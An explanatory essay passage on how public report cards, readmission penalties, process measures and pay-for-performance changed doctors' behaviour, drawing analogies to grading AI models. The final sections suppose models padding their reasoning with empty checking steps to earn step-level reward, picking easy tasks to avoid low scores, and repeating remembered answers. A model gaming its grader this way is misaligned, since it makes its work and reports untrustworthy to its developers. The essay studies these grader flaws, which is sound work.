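The last three rows have the same score, although one of the changes prevents a death, one causes two deaths and one has no effect on deaths. The fuller records in the last row are accurate, but exaggerated records would have the same effect on the score.

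Better risk adjustment would help, but it wouldn't remove every reason to avoid sick patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two other reasons. If skill matters most for the sickest patients, weak surgeons can hide their lack of skill by treating healthy ones, who do well with almost any surgeon. Luck also matters, because published ratings often cover few patients. A surgeon with a true death rate of 2% has about a one in twenty chance of losing at least five patients in 100. A bad year at the bottom of a public ranking can hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a lucky year helps it, so a cautious surgeon has reason to avoid cases with the least predictable results.

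### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Early studies of New York reported dramatic improvements. But in one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

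The early studies counted deaths among patients who had surgery, so they could not separate the second and third rows of the table above. Dranove and colleagues instead followed all older Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.8 million cases. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was in this group. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used a hospital stay in the previous year as a sign that a patient was already ill.

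Bypass patients in the two states became healthier compared with those elsewhere. Their hospital spending and days in hospital in the year before surgery fell by about 4% to 5%, with no such fall among heart attack patients as a whole. The table gives the estimated effects on heart attack patients within a year of admission, assuming the report cards took effect in 1991 in New York and in 1993 in Pennsylvania.

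| Change, in percentage points | No hospital stay in previous year | Hospital stay in previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| Had angioplasty | −1.73 | −1.50 |
| Returned with heart failure | −0.20 | +2.07 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| Died | +0.37 | +0.35 |

The rise in returns with heart failure among the sicker patients is large relative to the 9.4% who would normally return for that reason. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because neither figure in the last row is statistically reliable. However, an alternative analysis that uses 1993 as the starting year for both states shows a statistically reliable increase of 0.82 points among the sicker patients.

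The sicker group was about as likely to have a bypass as before, and the average bypass patient became healthier mainly because surgeons operated on more people who weren't very ill. Surgeons turning sick patients away therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the harm to those patients, although bypass surgery did fall by about one percentage point among them when the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison. The harm may also have come through changes in other treatment. Angioplasty, which opens the artery from inside with a balloon, became less common, and fewer patients had their arteries examined within a day of admission.

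The report cards also had a benefit. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as earlier patients there, while those at other hospitals were between a tenth and a fifth less ill than their predecessors on the same measures. This suggests that difficult cases were reaching hospitals better equipped for them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so the researchers couldn't tell whether surgeons improved later.

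Doctors who want to avoid risk may also rely on crude signs of it. A 2005 study of New York by Werner and colleagues found that the gap in bypass surgery rates between white patients and black and Hispanic patients widened after the report cards appeared. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review by Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), lists the increase in the gap as 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points relative to comparison states.

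### Fewer procedures, with no clear change in deaths

*Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared older heart attack patients in three states that published angioplasty results with patients in seven nearby states that did not. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had the procedure, compared with 42.7% in the other states. Among patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the figures were 41.5% and 46.7%.

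Massachusetts introduced reporting during the study, which allows a comparison over time:

| Share of patients who had the procedure | Before reporting | After reporting |
|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks, Massachusetts | 40.6% | 41.1% |
| All heart attacks, non-reporting states | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Shock or cardiac arrest, Massachusetts | 44.2% | 43.9% |
| Shock or cardiac arrest, non-reporting states | 36.6% | 44.8% |

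Doctors in Massachusetts kept performing the procedure at about the same rate while doctors in other states performed it more often, especially on the patients in greatest danger. This is evidence that reporting discouraged the procedure only if the rate in Massachusetts would otherwise have risen too. Massachusetts had started with a much higher rate for the most dangerous cases, so the other states may have been catching up.

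Overall death rates did not differ between reporting and non-reporting states. *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2012) suggests that doctors in reporting states did fewer procedures either because they feared bad results or because the operations they skipped were futile or unnecessary. In an editorial reported by MDedge, the cardiologist Mauro Moscucci similarly suggested looking for procedures that meet current guidelines but do not benefit some patients.

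Equal death rates don't rule out harm from withholding angioplasty, because the effect would be hard to see. If angioplasty saves one in every 20 patients who receive it, withholding it from an extra 5% of patients would raise the overall death rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

New York tried to reduce the pressure to avoid risk. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in 2006 the state stopped including heart attack patients with cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, in its public reports. Researchers compared 45,977 such patients in New York and four other states before and after the change. Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* reports that more of New York's shock patients were offered the procedure after the change, and that this shift differed reliably from the trend in the other states. New York still lagged behind those states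 throughout the study. The researchers attributed this to continuing caution among doctors. That is plausible, because doctors must often decide before they know whether a patient will be excluded from the reports.

If the hardest cases don't count toward their grades, doctors have one less reason to avoid those cases, but they also lose any incentive the grades gave them to treat those cases well.

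### Does publishing results help patients choose or doctors improve?

Prang and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of public reporting from 2000 to 2020, and most found positive effects. They rate the evidence as moderate, meaning that more than half of the studies on a question found a significant benefit, however small. They covered most studies of bypass surgery and angioplasty in a separate review, so the favourable total is weak evidence about the procedures where doctors avoiding high-risk patients has caused most concern. Reviews of heart procedures are also mostly favourable, according to *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019), though the studies vary too much for a firm conclusion.

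Patients seem to make limited use of the figures. In a US experiment, 6.8% of women who saw information about hospitals' caesarean rates chose a hospital with a low rate, compared with 7.0% of those who didn't see it. In Pennsylvania, report cards didn't measurably change referrals to heart surgeons with high or low death rates. In New York, however, surgeons with worse results had about 7% to 8% lower odds of being selected.

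If patients rarely respond, any improvement has to come from the hospitals. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care for patients* compared 135 Japanese hospitals that joined a government reporting project with 135 matched hospitals that did not. Among 30,220 heart attack patients, 13.2% died in hospital in both groups, and joining was not significantly associated with the change in death rates over time. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

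### Penalties for readmission

Readmission is another result that a health system can count, and it is much more common than death after surgery. In October 2012, Medicare, the US government insurer for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals where more patients than expected returned within 30 days. The first penalties covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

A hospital can reduce readmissions by treating patients better or arranging more care at home. It can also do so by turning away people who need a bed, or by keeping them under observation without admitting them. Patients who die at home also aren't counted as readmissions.

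Two research teams reached different conclusions in 2018 about whether the penalties increased deaths. Wadhera and colleagues found that deaths in the month after discharge rose among heart failure patients after the programme began, mostly among those who had not returned to hospital. Khera and colleagues also found that these deaths rose, but did not attribute the rise to the programme because the rise had begun earlier and did not clearly change when Medicare announced or introduced the penalties. The teams disagree about whether an existing rise sped up. That is hard to establish because the policy applied to almost all large US hospitals at once, leaving few unaffected ones for comparison.

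The benefit is also uncertain. Ody and colleagues reported in 2019 that part of the apparent fall in readmissions came from a change in billing software. Hospitals could now list more diagnoses for each patient, which made their patients look sicker and raised the number of readmissions that Medicare expected. The last row of the surgeon's table shows the same effect on a smaller scale, and it can happen without hospitals intending to deceive anyone.

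### When a required step says little about the result

Hospitals have less to gain from refusing sick patients when they are graded on steps rather than results, because the sickest patient can still receive the right drug on time. That makes grading steps attractive. But in 2006, Werner and Bradlow compared US hospitals' published process scores for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia with their death rates, and found that hospitals with high scores had only slightly lower death rates than those with low scores.

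Even when a step is useful, we should expect hospitals' scores on it to be only weakly related to their death rates. Suppose a drug cuts a patient's risk of death from 10% to 9%. If one hospital gives it to 95% of patients and another to 85%, their death rates will differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Differences in unscored care can easily have a larger effect. So the weak relationship doesn't mean that the steps were useless, but a patient would learn little from the scores about the chance of surviving.

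*Public Reporting on the Quality of Care* describes a similar gap over time in Korea. Between 2007 and 2012, while the government published hospitals' performance, hospitals treated a growing share of heart attack patients promptly. Death rates did not change for the type of heart attack that most needs the artery reopened quickly. They fell for the other type, although the paper concludes that outcomes did not significantly change. Because there was no comparison group, we can't be very confident that the reporting caused either trend.

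Publishing a measure often changes the step itself. In the Italian region of Lazio, hip fracture patients became 34% more likely to have surgery within 48 hours, and heart attack patients became 31% more likely to have angioplasty within that time. Prang and colleagues count both changes as improvements, but they count a 2% rise in first-time caesareans over the same period as a harm.

### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

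Requiring a step too early can also do harm. US hospitals used to report how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. The rule had a sensible basis, because patients treated early seemed more likely to survive. But doctors may need hours to find out whether pneumonia is causing a patient's cough and fever. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2008 that the rule was a flawed measure that encouraged doctors to prescribe antibiotics before they knew the cause. By then, regulators had extended the limit to six hours.

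The reason is that the scoring counted only patients who turned out to have pneumonia, so unnecessary prescriptions didn't lower a hospital's score. If 100 patients arrive with similar symptoms and ten have pneumonia, a doctor who immediately gives all 100 antibiotics scores 100%. A doctor who waits for X-rays and treats eight of the ten in time scores 80%, but spares the 90 patients without pneumonia a drug they don't need.

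The antibiotic was the right treatment for the patients counted in the score, but the rule didn't require the doctor to have a good reason to give it at that moment. A grader that checked whether a model's reasoning included certain steps, but not whether those steps were justified, would have the same flaw.

Under fee-for-service, the traditional payment method in many countries, doctors are paid for each step, such as a consultation, test or procedure. *Physician payment methods* (Rudmik, Wranik and Rudisill-Michaelsen, 2014) reports that this tends to raise spending, mainly because doctors provide more services, and that researchers struggle to tell which of the extra services patients needed. Training a model on the sum of its step scores similarly rewards it for padding its reasoning with harmless steps.

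Fee-for-service at least removes one reason to prefer healthy patients, because doctors earn more when they provide more treatment. Under capitation, a doctor receives a fixed sum per patient, so a sick patient takes more work for the same payment. When Norway moved doctors from fees to capitation, they referred more patients elsewhere for services they could have provided themselves. Capitation, like results-based grading, therefore encourages doctors to select patients. Clinicians have this incentive whenever the grade or payment doesn't fully account for how difficult a case is.

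### What remains when the payments stop

Paying clinicians for a step may not teach them that it is worth doing once the payments end. From 1999, Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, paid 35 facilities in northern California for meeting targets that included screening people with diabetes for eye disease. The screening rate rose from 84.9% to 88.1% over five years of payments. Four years after the payments ended, it had fallen to 80.5%, lower than at the start.

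Herbst and Emmert take these figures from a study by Lester and colleagues, which followed 2.5 million adults. All the facilities lost the payment, so other changes could have contributed to the decline. But patients probably did receive fewer checks, because the measure counted visits to an eye department, which would be hard to lose through careless note-taking.

In general practice, doctors write most of the record themselves, so it is harder to tell whether a change in the record reflects a change in care. A UK scheme pays practices for meeting quality indicators, and in 2014 it stopped paying English practices for some of them. Minchin and colleagues reported in 2018 that recorded performance fell immediately on those indicators but changed little on the ones that still carried payments. The largest falls were in advice about lifestyle.

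A doctor may still advise a patient to exercise but no longer tick the box, and may have ticked it after a very short conversation when the payments were in place. Minchin and colleagues accept that part of the fall probably came from less recording. They also found falls in indicators that depend on laboratory tests, which suggests that some patients received less care. So the payments had increased both care and paperwork, and the records alone can't show how much of each.

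### Paying for both

Petersen and colleagues hoped to limit the weaknesses of each kind of measure by combining them. They enrolled 83 doctors at 12 hospital clinics for US military veterans and randomly assigned each clinic to bonuses for individual doctors, bonuses for the whole group, both or neither. Doctors could earn money by using recommended drugs and by bringing a patient's blood pressure down to the target. If the pressure stayed high, they could still earn money by responding appropriately, such as by changing the treatment. They could therefore earn bonuses without avoiding patients whose blood pressure was hard to control.

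The team reported in 2013 that bonuses for individual doctors increased the share of patients who either reached the target or received an appropriate response. The bonuses did not increase the use of recommended drugs compared with the clinics that had no bonuses, and the improvement faded after payments stopped. Because each group had only three clinics, the trial could reliably detect only large differences, which the team calculated to be about 15 to 17 percentage points. It also could not show which part of the combined payment had worked.

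### Paying for inputs or results in Karnataka

Most of this evidence comes from comparing places or periods that also differed in other ways. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) tested the two approaches directly by randomly assigning private maternity providers in rural Karnataka, India, to contracts that paid either for the care they gave or for their patients' health.

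*Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, describes a trial with 135 providers. Input contracts paid 38 of them for improving the care they gave during pregnancy, at birth and afterwards. Output contracts paid another 53 for reducing three dangerous conditions in mothers: heavy bleeding after birth, pre-eclampsia (a disorder involving high blood pressure) and sepsis. The output group also earned a bonus if no newborn died. The remaining 44 providers had no incentive. All providers received the same official guidelines on good maternity care, so the input group did not have better information about what to do.

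Under either contract, a provider could earn up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly more than 15% of a specialist's salary. After about a year, the researchers surveyed 2,895 mothers who had recently given birth.

| | Input contract | Output contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in heavy bleeding, percentage points | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Fall relative to providers without a contract | 23% | 20% |
| Average payment per provider, rupees | 13,850 | 56,812 |

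The two contracts reduced bleeding by almost the same amount. One likely reason is that providers in both groups changed their care in similar ways, such as giving more drugs to prevent bleeding. Neither contract reduced sepsis, pre-eclampsia or newborn deaths. Almost all providers already used gloves, which left less room to reduce sepsis. Providers also believed newborn deaths depended mostly on what happened at home. Those with output contracts may have concentrated on bleeding because it was the result they felt able to change.

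Paying for results cost about four times as much as paying for steps. Part of that gap depends on the prices the researchers set, so the ratio doesn't apply generally. But some extra cost is likely whenever a contract pays providers a bonus if the measured rate of a bad outcome falls below a baseline and takes nothing back if it rises, because the payer also rewards drops that happen by chance.

Results also varied with skill under the output contract, where bleeding fell by 11 percentage points more among patients of providers with advanced obstetric training than among patients of less qualified providers. Under the input contract, providers with different qualifications did about equally well. J-PAL reports that the skilled providers seemed more likely to try new ways of delivering care. In the published paper, Mohanan and colleagues say only that these providers "may have performed better",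 a sensible caution because splitting 53 providers by qualification leaves small groups.

It makes sense that skilled providers would benefit more from freedom, since they know several ways to prevent bleeding and can choose the one that suits the patient. Less skilled providers are better off following the list. In the causal-reasoning experiments, RLVR likewise improved the reasoning of the larger model but not of the smaller one. In Karnataka, though, conscientiousness mattered as well as ability. The output contract reduced bleeding by 13.3 points among the less conscientious providers, who usually performed worse, and had no effect among the more conscientious ones.

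The trial nearly isolates the effect of what is graded, because both contracts paid providers at the end. Providers with an input contract received no separate reward after each injection or examination, so that contract is more like one grade for a complete piece of reasoning than like step-level credit. It worked as well as paying for results and cost less, in a setting where the steps that prevent the harm were already known.

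### Checklists in clinical examinations

Medical schools face the same choice when they test students. In an objective structured clinical examination, a candidate moves between rooms and treats actors who play patients. An examiner can tick off a list of questions and actions, or rate how well the candidate handled the case overall.

In 1999, Hodges and colleagues compared overall ratings with checklist scores for medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family doctors. The experienced doctors received the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores. If a checklist measures clinical skill, they should have scored highest on that too.

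Suppose a checklist for chest pain contains 20 questions. An experienced doctor recognises the likely cause after four, asks four more to rule out the dangerous alternatives and makes the right diagnosis, but scores 40%. A student asks all 20, doesn't see how the answers fit together and scores 100%. The checklist gives credit only for collecting information, but much of the doctor's skill lies in knowing which questions are unnecessary.

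McIlroy and colleagues reported in 2002 that medical students behaved differently in a clinical skills examination depending on whether they expected to be graded with a checklist or an overall rating. A school that uses checklists may therefore train its students to ask lists of questions, and may also fail to notice which students can reason without them.

Overall ratings also have weaknesses, because they depend on the examiner's judgement. An examiner who knows that a candidate reached the wrong diagnosis may rate the same interview more harshly, just as anaesthetists judged care more severely after a permanent injury. A checklist may also be better for beginners, because a student who skips 12 questions probably hasn't ruled anything out. Omissions are also the errors that medical PRMs are worst at detecting.

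A payment scheme called MedEncentive allows justified exceptions to guidelines. Its software shows the doctor a guideline for the patient's diagnosis. The doctor earns 10% more for following it or for giving a reason to depart from it, and loses money for rejecting it without a valid reason. Unlike a fixed checklist or a check of the result, this rule makes an expert's shortcut acceptable if the expert can defend it. In the scheme's first year in the small city of Duncan, Oklahoma, total health spending fell by about 11.5%, but this is a single before-and-after comparison of costs and doesn't show whether patients were better off.

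### How far the comparison with models goes

The main danger of grading surgeons on results is that they may send difficult patients to someone else. This danger mostly disappears in answer-only training, because the developer usually chooses the questions and a blank answer earns nothing. It could return if a developer scored a model only on the questions it chose to attempt, or let an agent pick its own tasks. A model can still guess at a question it can't avoid, and under GRPO, problems it always fails provide no training signal even though it never refused them.

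The comparison with medicine applies more directly to grading steps. A grader who sees only the record will be satisfied by a doctor who ticks a box after a hurried conversation, or by a model that adds a line of empty checking. A blood test or patient survey can provide a second source of evidence about the doctor's work, but the model's record is the reasoning trace itself, and a true sentence in it may have played no part in reaching the answer.

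Doctors stopped doing some of the paid steps when the payments ended, presumably because they had always known they were doing them for the money. A model, by contrast, keeps a habit of padding or box-ticking after the reward ends, because its weights don't change until it is trained further.

Skipped steps are harder to interpret in a model than in an experienced doctor. A doctor who asks eight questions instead of 20 usually knows which ones matter. A model that jumps to an answer may have used a valid shorter method, or it may have repeated an answer it remembered. Neither a checklist nor an answer check can tell these apart, because the checklist marks both down and the answer check accepts both. An examiner can ask the doctor to explain, or change one symptom and see whether the diagnosis changes with it. Changing the numbers in a problem tests a model in the same way, since a remembered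 answer will then be wrong and a sound shortcut will still work.
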